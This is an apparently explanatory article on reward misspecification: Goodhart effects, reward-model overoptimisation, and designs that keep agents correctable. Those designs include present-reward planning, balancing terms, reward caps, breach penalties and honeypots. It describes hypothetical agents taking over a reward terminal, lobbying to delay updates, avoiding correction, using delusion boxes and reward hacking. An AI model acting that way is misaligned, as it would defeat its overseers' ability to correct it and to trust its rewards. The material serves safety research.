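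Optimization can work much better when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Under slightly stronger conditions, they found a similar split when selecting answers that score above a rising threshold. The selected answers keep improving if the errors are light-tailed, but end up no better than average if the errors are heavy-tailed.

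The good result requires the errors to be independent of V. In one of their examples, V is normally distributed, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors when V is between −1 and 1 but scores every other answer perfectly. The errors vary more than V does, so almost all answers scoring above a high threshold have a true value of at most 1, no matter how far the threshold is raised. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence did not change the kind of Goodhart effect in the light-tailed cases they analysed, so evidently only some forms of dependence matter.

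It also matters whether the error or the goal has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between a measure and the goal weakens very slowly as the measure is maximised, whereas power-law errors can make the correlation negative. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, maximising the measure remains useful, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extremely good outcome than from an extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign Goodhart.

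A different penalty can prevent some of these failures. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the two new models in the Pareto example would have divergences of about 2.4 and 3.5, so the more extreme model would no longer receive the smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average score if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ above 0. Some heavy tails meet this condition, but Pareto tails do not. In the Pareto example, a limit on the order-2 divergence would still allow unlimited gains, and only orders above 3 would prevent them.

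### What researchers have measured

The theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that harmful models exist within the KL limit, but training might not find them. The theorem also applies only if the scores are heavy-tailed. To check whether they are, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the evidence for Starling on random text was ambiguous.

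They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence. They couldn't rule out more extreme scores, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

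Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimisation, which is puzzling because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, so the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

Gui and colleagues worked out how best-of-N behaves when true value has an upper limit and the errors in the scores are independent of true value. With normal errors, the chosen answer's true value approaches the upper limit as N grows. With errors that have exponential tails, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average. If the errors are instead normal but largest for the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one, because the highest scores then belong to bad answers with large errors.

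They then examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 model-task pairs, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points for InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, and by about 8 points for Nemotron-340B. For Eurus-RM-7B, the share was highest when choosing from two programs and 6 points lower when choosing from 32.

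On this evidence, most current reward models withstand modest searches, though a model can still fail badly on a particular task. The tests provide little evidence about much stronger searches. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one kind of heavy-tailed error caused no decline up to N = 512, even though the theory implies that a decline must eventually come.

Evidence about heavy-tailed rewards in training comes mainly from artificial cases. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they stretched the scores of a small reward model by raising them to powers as high as 10. They trained a language model on the stretched scores and used a stronger reward model to evaluate the results. Under a KL penalty, higher training scores did not reliably correspond to higher scores from the stronger model. Higher-order Rényi penalties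 made the two scores agree more closely and also worked better than KL in a test with adversarial text that exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A reward model can also make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, for instance by rewarding a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the learned reward as

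r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature such as a confident tone, and α is between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty with strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small β means strong optimisation, which magnifies small differences in reward.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the language model has two possible answers. The plain answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0, so its reward is 0.54. The confident answer has q = 0.3 and s = 1, so its reward is 0.58. The original model gives the confident answer 1% of the time. This rises to about 3% at β = 0.04, 36% at β = 0.01 and 97% at β = 0.005. At β = 0.005, the average chance of an acceptable answer is 32%, down from 89% in the original model. This theoretical result shows that strong optimisation can do harm even when no reward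 is large and no error is heavy-tailed.

People's choices can introduce a pattern of this kind. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant might wrongly conclude that she likes the taste. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake in an environment with three states. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0, and usually takes a long time to leave. It then reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there it can move to a terminal goal with a large reward M. After that, it returns to the common state.

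Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps repeating the full trip earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that a learned reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 per step, because people value getting there. Staying at the instrumental goal forever then earns 5 per step under the learned function, while repeating the full trip earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

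Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if M is large enough and leaving the common state takes long enough. They also showed how a standard method of reward learning can cause the confusion. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards they have seen, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. For a certain kind of comparison, the method then learns each state's value as a step towards later rewards, instead of the reward in that state. This error remains even with unlimited data.

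A reward function can also leave out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an agent that divides limited resources among several things people care about but is rewarded for only some of them. Suppose a factory has 100 units of resources to divide between speed and safety, and people's utility is ln(speed) + ln(safety). The agent's reward is ln(speed) alone, and at first 60 units are idle.

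| Speed | Safety | Agent's reward | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

The agent helps people while it uses idle resources. Once those run out, it can increase speed only by taking resources from safety, and people's utility falls without limit as safety approaches zero. The last step in the table raises the agent's reward by only 0.01 but lowers people's utility by 4.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave exact conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective indefinitely makes people's utility arbitrarily low. They also showed that people can do better if they can update the objective along the way.

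### Bayesian shrinkage and when it fails

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution of the values one would have expected before making the estimate. Suppose true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. If a plan's estimate is x, its expected true value is

m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

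This moves every estimate towards m, and unreliable estimates furthest. Karnofsky's adjustment of extraordinary claims is a special case. If τ and σ are both 1 and m is 0, the best of 1,000 estimates averages about 4.6, and the formula halves it to 2.3, the plan's average true value. The correction works even though the planner picked the highest estimate, because it already takes all the estimates into account.

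Shrinkage can also change which plan the planner chooses. In the box example, the errors on the nine unreliable labels have a standard deviation of about 8.2. If someone expects boxes to hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula lowers the 60 to about 49. The box with exactly 50 coins is then the better choice.

Ben-Haim objects that we need some basis for choosing the prior and the distribution of errors. With many similar plans, a statistician can estimate both from the plans themselves, using a method called hierarchical Bayes. But a plan with an absurdly high estimate may be unlike anything the planner has tried, in which case ordinary plans provide little evidence about how wrong its estimate could be.

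The formula also fails if it assumes normal errors when the real errors are heavy-tailed. With τ and σ both set to 1, it would lower an estimate of 12,800 to 6,400, although the plan is worthless. If the planner knew that true values were normal and errors followed the Pareto distribution, it would conclude that such an estimate was almost certainly a mistake and expect a value close to the prior average. A plan with a moderately high estimate could then be a better choice than the one with the highest. A correction that only rescales the estimates can't change which plan is chosen, because it leaves them in the same order.

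Shrinkage designed for random errors doesn't correct a reward function that favours a confident tone, rewards means as if they were ends, or leaves out safety, because these errors don't average out to zero. Shrinkage wouldn't stop the paperclip agent either, because that agent's estimate is accurate.

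## Scoring future plans with the present reward function

The paperclip agent takes over its terminal because its reward formula scores each future step with the reward function the terminal will hold at that step. The most direct remedy is to score every future step with the function the terminal holds now. Everitt and colleagues call this current reward function optimisation and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function.

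The redesigned agent differs from an ordinary one only in which reward function it uses to score future states. Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. At step k, an ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest expected total of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over the steps ahead. The redesigned agent uses R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, where Θₖ is the function it has when it chooses. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the agent as simulating the states that each policy would probably lead to, then evaluating them with its current function. Only a planner can do this directly. A model-free agent learns from the rewards it receives, which come from whichever function is in force at the time.

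### Reading a causal influence diagram

Holtman and Everitt et al. use causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else, such as the state of the environment. A solid arrow points from a cause to something it can directly affect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

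An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if the arrows in the diagram form a path from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Without a path from a decision, the agent can't affect the thing, and without a path to a reward, the agent gains nothing by affecting it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but a path doesn't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

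In the unsafe agent's diagram, the action at step 0 affects the reward at step 1 along two paths. One runs through the state of the environment, and the agent can raise the reward this way by making paperclips. The other runs through the terminal's signal, which determines how the agent scores that step, so the agent can also raise the reward by entering the huge function.

Holtman's safer design, the counterfactual input terminal agent, removes the path through the terminal. In its planning world, the arrow to each reward starts from the signal at step 0 instead of from a later signal. The step 0 signal has already arrived when the agent chooses, so no action can change it. The later signals stay in the diagram, and the agent may predict them accurately, but they no longer affect any reward. The planning world is "counterfactual" because, by design, it misrepresents how the real terminal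 works.

Holtman calls the result indifference, and defines an agent as indifferent to the terminal signal if replacing the planning world's prediction of that signal with any other signal never changes the agent's expected utility. Indifference alone is easy to achieve, since deleting every reward from the diagram makes the agent indifferent to everything, but this also makes the agent useless. The hard part is cutting the harmful paths while keeping the agent's behaviour useful.

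### The paperclip choice in the safer agent

The safer agent scores both actions with the paperclip function, so making paperclips scores higher, 19 to 9, over two steps. Even a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth less than making paperclips. The number 10^10000 no longer appears in the calculation, so choosing a larger number for the new function doesn't help.

The agent also has no direct reason to stop its owners from using the terminal. Suppose they enter a function that counts staples. At the next step, the agent builds a new planning world, scores it with the staple function and starts making staples. It would do the same if a thief had entered the function. The design only shapes the agent's incentives, so people have to secure the terminal. If someone entered the huge function, the agent would adopt that too. Every plan would then earn 10^10000 at every step, so the agent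 would have no reason to choose one over another.

### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Scoring plans with the present function only partly determines how an agent treats a correction. Its behavior also depends on whether its planning accounts for how a new function would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the reward function can change. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for every rock and every diamond in the goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent flip the numbers itself.

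| Agent | How it scores a future state | What it assumes about its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | With the function in force then | They will serve the function in force then | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Foresees the change | With the present function | They will serve the function in force then | Avoids the user and the two squares, and collects rocks |
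| Ignores the change | With the present function | They will serve the present function | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees the change scores its plans with its present function, under which a rock in the goal area is worth 1 at every step and a diamond is worth −1. If it steps on the user's square, it will later fetch a diamond, which the present function scores at −1 per step. If it walks around the user, it can leave a rock in the goal area and score 1 per step, so it prefers this plan. Everitt and colleagues attribute the familiar argument that a capable agent will protect its goals to Steve Omohundro.

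The agent that ignores the change makes its plans as if it will collect rocks forever, so it treats the user's square like any other on its route. When it crosses that square, its reward function changes and it starts collecting diamonds. It may have to push out rocks that it pushed in earlier. Everitt and colleagues call such reversals time-inconsistency, and they call the two designs "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring". The TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction either. It gets corrected here because the user stands in its way, and it would have no reason to make a detour to a user in a far corner.

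These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues read off the missing arrows in their diagrams:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function scores only states of the world. It gives no reward for which reward function the agent will have later.
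- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next in the world. Otherwise, an agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal that the agent that foresees the change can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. The agent that ignores the change has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this result depends only on privacy and the restriction to states. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions.

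Neither design is always better, because an agent that protects its reward function also protects it from accidents, while an agent that ignores changes lets people correct it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes, and that some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent takes next, may take them into account. Holtman's safer agent ignores changes because its planning world has no arrows from later terminal signals to later actions.

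### The balancing term

Before the 2021 design, Holtman had built an agent with the same behaviour in a different way. The 2020 version by Holtman leaves the path through the terminal in place and pays the agent compensation whenever the function changes. Let i be the payload function that the terminal holds now, and p the one it held a step earlier. The container reward function is

R = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i

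Here x and x′ are the states of the rest of the world before and after the step. V_p is the utility an agent could expect from this point on if it kept function p forever, and V_i is the same for function i. As long as nobody changes the function, p and i are the same and the last two terms cancel. When the function changes, these terms compensate the agent for exactly the difference between the utility it could have expected under the old function and the utility it can expect under the new one.

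In the paperclip example with γ = 0.9 and an endless future, making paperclips forever is worth V_p = 100, and the huge reward function is worth V_i = 10^10001. At the step when the new function takes effect, the agent receives 10^10000 + 100 − 10^10001. Its later rewards add 9 × 10^10000 after discounting. The huge amounts cancel, leaving a total of 100, the same as without the change. Going to the terminal would also lose the agent a step of production, so it keeps making paperclips.

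This cancellation requires exact arithmetic. In double precision, with 10^300 in place of 10^10000, rounding could leave a remainder of around 10^285, positive or negative, which would determine the agent's choice. The 2021 design avoids this risk because its planning world never runs the new function.

Holtman proves that the 2020 agent always takes the same next action as an agent whose present payload function will never change, provided that the terminal correctly reports the previous function. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. This second proof also assumes that the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, a condition much like privacy.

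A small simulation shows the difference in behaviour. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Its first payload function gives 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people who have come to prefer electric cars replace this with a function that gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to delay the update. Each act of lobbying delays it by a set number of steps, L.

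Without the balancing term, lobbying increases the agent's total reward. The agent gives up one petrol car, which would add 2, but each step of delay adds 10, because ten petrol cars yield 20 before the update and ten electric cars yield only 10 after it. The baseline agent lobbied at every level of L above zero that Holtman tried, and at the highest levels people never made the update. The agent with the balancing term built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the update and built electric cars for the rest of the run. It didn't lobby at any level of L. Both agents follow optimal policies that the simulator computed, so the result illustrates the proof and isn't evidence about trained systems. If people later changed their minds and asked for petrol cars again, the agent with the balancing term wouldn't resist that update either, even if it was a mistake.

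The drawback of this obedience is what Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. The agent can predict an update and still plan as if it will never happen. In one run, just before the update, the agent stopped production to build new equipment for making petrol cars, which it never used. In another, the electric car equipment would break at step 10 unless the agent did maintenance at step 3. The agent was still making petrol cars at step 3, so it skipped the maintenance and lost the ability to build electric cars soon after people had asked for them. Adding a penalty to the payload function made the agent do the maintenance, but this fix requires designers to foresee which abilities they will want the agent to keep.

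### Scrap metal, simulated attacks and sub-agents

The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but not to the physical terminal. Holtman points out that the terminal's metal can still become paperclips and its components can serve as spare parts for the factory, so the agent might take the terminal apart without caring what the terminal does. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap and spare parts closer by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the most efficient way to get materials. This works only if the agent's learning system represents those supplies accurately in the planning world.

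The people in the planning world cause a subtler problem. They are the agent's models of real people, in a future where the terminal has stopped working, and Holtman's second simulation lets them react to this. If the factory keeps making petrol cars for three steps after an update, people conclude that something is broken and disable the petrol car equipment by force. The agent can delay this attack by lobbying, too.

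In the real world of the simulation, the attack never happens, because the agent obeys the update. But the balancing term includes V_p, the value of a future in which the agent keeps making petrol cars, and that future now contains the attack, so the compensation is smaller than in the first simulation. Each step the agent delays the real update adds a step of petrol production before the imagined attack can begin. At values of L from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent lobbied real people to delay the update. At lower values, lobbying gained too little time to be worthwhile. At values of 1 and above, the agent could hold off the imagined attack by lobbying in the imagined future, so it had no reason to delay the real update.

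Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears for the most powerful agents in this example, but doubts that designers can remove the remaining incentive in every real case. Designers might also edit the planning world to give the people in it stronger weapons, hoping to make the agent less willing to start a fight. Based on this result, Holtman warns that the edit could make this kind of agent more dangerous in the real world.

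An agent rewarded for making paperclips may also build other agents, because a second paperclip machine would raise the count. The reward function never changes in the agent's planning world, so giving the sub-agent an input terminal would use resources without adding paperclips. If people later switched the main agent to staples, the sub-agent could continue making paperclips. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency to be unsolved.

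### The delusion box

Scoring the future with the present reward function doesn't protect against an agent that falsifies the function's inputs, such as the count from a paperclip sensor. In a diagram, the incentive to do this follows a path from the action through the sensor reading to the reward. The path doesn't pass through any later reward function, so rerouting the terminal's arrows doesn't remove it.

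Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) uses a "delusion box" to model this kind of tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and at each step the agent can give it a program that changes what the agent perceives. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

Consider an agent whose reward is part of what it perceives and always lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that such a box exists, and expects an average reward of r per step by working honestly. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent expects perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

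P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, a probability above two-thirds is enough, but if it earns 0.9, the agent must be about 91% sure. The reward doesn't have to be absurdly large, though a far smaller probability would be enough if it were unlimited.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a particular goal would also use the box, to show itself whatever counts as success, and that an agent seeking to predict its own perceptions would use it to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it has made up. They offer arguments for these claims but not full proofs. They also note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which introduced the remedy for one kind of tampering, would not prevent an agent from using the box.

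Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. Their owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and values their well-being, not the sight of them. A film can occupy the owner's senses without changing that belief. Similarly, if a paperclip agent knows it has altered its counter, its model would still contain only ten paperclips.

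Hibbard's main example is a small world with three variables, each true or false. The agent can see two of them, and earns 1 at each step if its action matches the third, which is hidden. The variables follow a fixed pattern except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips, so the agent has to keep watching to know its current place in the pattern. It could use a delusion box to show itself anything, but it would then lose track of the pattern, and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance, which earns an average of 0.5 per step. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box in this example.

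Hibbard states several limits to the argument. It covers particular examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid delusion. The agent avoids the box because it needs information, so in a world without chance, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. Designers must also describe what they value before they know what the learned model will look like. If they want "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health, and it may find neither. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

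Everitt and colleagues generalise the proposal by having the reward function take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its sensor data. The reward then depends on how the agent stores those beliefs. Suppose one version of its model represents 90% confidence in a statement as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the old version would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining, while one that ignores changes to its model will not. The same is true of changes to the reward function. Even if the agent ignores changes to its model, the reward function has to interpret its beliefs correctly, or the agent can steer itself into beliefs that the function misinterprets.

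Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In a version of their grid where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. This removes the incentive to use the pictures, but designers who know the right moves in such detail could program the agent to make them directly.

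### A version for agents that learn from experience

All these results concern idealised planners. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, from June 2026, adapts the principle to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Training on a spurious reward can teach the agent to seek more of it, so the method checks suspicious experiences before storing them.

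The agent maintains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to come. If a new reward is close to the prediction, the agent stores the experience without a check. Otherwise, it does the following:

1. It makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
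2. It simulates the behaviour of both copies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with its present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score of a simulated run of n steps is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

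where each R is a predicted reward and Q is the estimated value of everything after the last step. The agent is thus asking what the experience would turn it into, and judging the result by its present standards. If the scores of both copies are always within ε of their true values, the check will reject any experience that lowers true performance by more than 2ε.

The experiments used seven environments, four small grids and three simulated robots, each with a planted flaw in the observed reward. For each environment, the researchers did ten training runs with different random seeds and compared the method with an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. They also tried a simpler version of the principle, which freezes the reward model after initial training and drops the check.

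| Environment | Planted flaw | Frozen reward model without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but collecting it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Matched the oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | Fell far below the oracle |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Fell below the oracle |
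| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Matched the oracle |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays +50 | Matched the oracle |
| Ant | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus | Matched the oracle |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with a lowered front pays a bonus | Matched the oracle |

The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. With the check, the agents eventually performed about as well as the oracle in all seven environments, without seeing the true reward. The frozen reward model did as well in five of them, so much of the benefit may come from not letting new rewards change the reward model. The check mattered most in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs without it ended below the oracle's worst run. With a frozen model, the agent can also exploit the model's mistakes. In one Ant run, the agent's predicted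 return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

The agents in the main experiments had considerable help, because they simulated behaviour with the environment's true dynamics. But a learned model worked equally well in Box Moving, the only environment where the researchers tried one. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only because the simulation tracked the real tomatoes rather than the bucket's illusion, which is close to assuming Hibbard's solution. The checks also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

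The most important requirement is a set of starting experiences without exploitation, from which the agent can learn what to value. For the grids, these came from safe versions with the flaw removed. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the bonus. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training on clean data prevented exploitation in every run, but without that training the method did no better than the ordinary learner. The clean data also has to resemble what the agent encounters later. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten made the check less reliable, although the change was purely visual.

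The check preserves the flaw if the agent has already learned to value it. For example, an agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, whose reward model had learned to value hitting targets, would score circling in the lagoon highly and accept every experience that made it better at circling.

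## Putting an upper limit on reward

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function can still gain by falsifying the readings that the function receives. Holtman proposes limiting how much a false reading can be worth. The paperclip sensor still sends a count at every step, but the agent's reward is the smaller of that count and a constant M:

R = min(M, sensor reading)

In the example, M is 5,000, a high estimate of how many paperclips the agent could make in a step even if it drastically improved its methods. With γ = 0.9, no plan can have a total reward above 5,000/(1 − 0.9) = 50,000. Holtman calls this maximum B.

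The planner applies the cap to every reading it predicts, so changing the hardware in the planning world cannot lift the cap. But the cap is part of the reward function, so an agent that could gain by entering a new function, as the first paperclip agent could, would enter one without a cap. The cap therefore requires either a fixed reward function or the safer terminal design. Holtman also suggests using that design to update M over the agent's lifetime.

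### What the cap achieves

Honest work at 10 paperclips per step is worth 100 in total. Suppose that tampering takes one step, during which the agent makes nothing, and that a success gives the maximum reward at every later step. It is then worth 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, the agent prefers tampering when

p > 100/45,000 ≈ 0.22%

Without the cap, the threshold was about 10^-9999, and no realistic security could reduce the chance of successful tampering below that. Good security might well reduce it below the capped threshold of 0.22%. The cap also limits how long the agent would work towards tampering. The agent would give up at most 58 steps of production to be sure of the reward from tampering, compared with more than 218,000 without the cap.

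The threshold is lower if the agent loses less by failing. If it can return to making paperclips after one wasted step, it risks only 10 paperclips, and a chance of success of about 1 in 4,500 is enough.

If honest work earns r per step and failure leaves nothing, the threshold is r/(γM), so what matters is how far the cap lies above honest output:

| Cap per step | Value of successful tampering | Chance of success needed |
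|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 0.22% |
| 500 | 4,500 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 20 | 180 | 56% |
| 11 | 99 | None is enough |

Only a cap close to honest output removes the gain altogether. Holtman's 2020 car factory design sets the cap at twice the production rate expected over the next few months, which corresponds to the row for 20. People then have to raise the cap as the factory improves.

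Even a tight cap doesn't prevent some kinds of tampering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that capping can prevent extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies, but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess gets the same reward with its eyes closed as it would in a clean room, so any cap that allows full reward for a clean room also allows it for closed eyes.

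The same paper suggests that designers might need to cap total reward instead of reward per step. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards is due to run for 1,000 steps, receiving a reward of 10 at each step. A plan that keeps it running for another million steps adds 10 million to its total, although no single reward exceeds 10.

### What a low cap hides

Early deep reinforcement learning systems also limited rewards, but they did so to make learning easier. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, received rewards based on changes in the game's score. Scores vary greatly between games, so its developers clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this made it easier to find a single learning step size that worked for all the games, but left the agent unable to tell large rewards from small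 ones.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100. After clipping, each is worth 1. An agent would therefore prefer two pellets to one ghost, although the ghost is worth at least twice as many points as the two pellets together. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, a clipped agent maximises the number of rewards it receives rather than their total size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this suits the design of many Atari games, so the results were usually good.

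Later systems kept the full rewards and rescaled the numbers the network learns from. One such method, Pop-Art, let an agent learn to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. The agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% without clipping. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near 0% without it.

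A safety cap set too low distorts an agent's choices in the same way. With a cap of 11, the paperclip agent would gain almost nothing from a new method that made 50 paperclips per step. Raising the cap to 5,000 would give it a strong reason to adopt the method, but would also let it gain much more from tampering.

### Penalties scaled to the cap

To keep a generous cap, designers can make tampering costly. Holtman places sensors like those in burglar alarms around the paperclip counter and around the agent's computer, creating a safety zone around each. When any object enters a zone, the computer receives a breach signal of 1, and the reward becomes

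R = min(M, sensor reading) − β × B × breach signal

Here β is a number the designers choose. If β is above 1, the penalty for a single step of detected intrusion is larger than the most the agent could ever gain by tampering. Without a cap on reward, the designers would have no maximum to scale the penalty to.

The agent may expect to avoid detection, so Holtman considers a plan with a 99% chance of going unnoticed. With β = 200, the penalty is 10 million, and a 1% chance of incurring it reduces the expected reward by 100,000. That is twice the most that tampering could gain, so the agent has no incentive to try. More generally, the expected penalty outweighs the gain whenever the chance of detection is above 1/β, or 0.5% in this case.

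The chance of detection is the agent's own prediction, which may be wrong. The robot with pink polka dots had a predicted detection risk of only 0.027% per step. At β = 200, one step in the safety zone would carry an expected penalty of 2,700, while successful tampering could earn up to 50,000. β would have to exceed about 3,700 to deter the agent.

Raising β makes the agent overprotective. Even at β = 200, if a storm or a burglar has a one-in-a-million chance of breaching a zone at each step, the expected loss is 10 per step, which equals the agent's entire honest output. The agent would give up almost half its production to halve that risk. A lower cap reduces this problem too. With M = 20, the maximum total is 200 and the penalty is 40,000, so the expected loss from the same risk is only 0.04 per step.

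The design also needs breach sensors inside the zones they guard and encryption on the links that carry their signals. If the agent sometimes tries random actions to learn, it must stop doing so during a breach, since a random movement could damage the computer.

### The honeypot button

A capable agent might find an easy way to fool the breach sensors, one that their designers overlooked. Holtman responds by giving the agent a more attractive target, a "honeypot" button inside a third safety zone. Pressing the button earns a reward H that is larger than B. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than H but smaller than the penalty for the other two.

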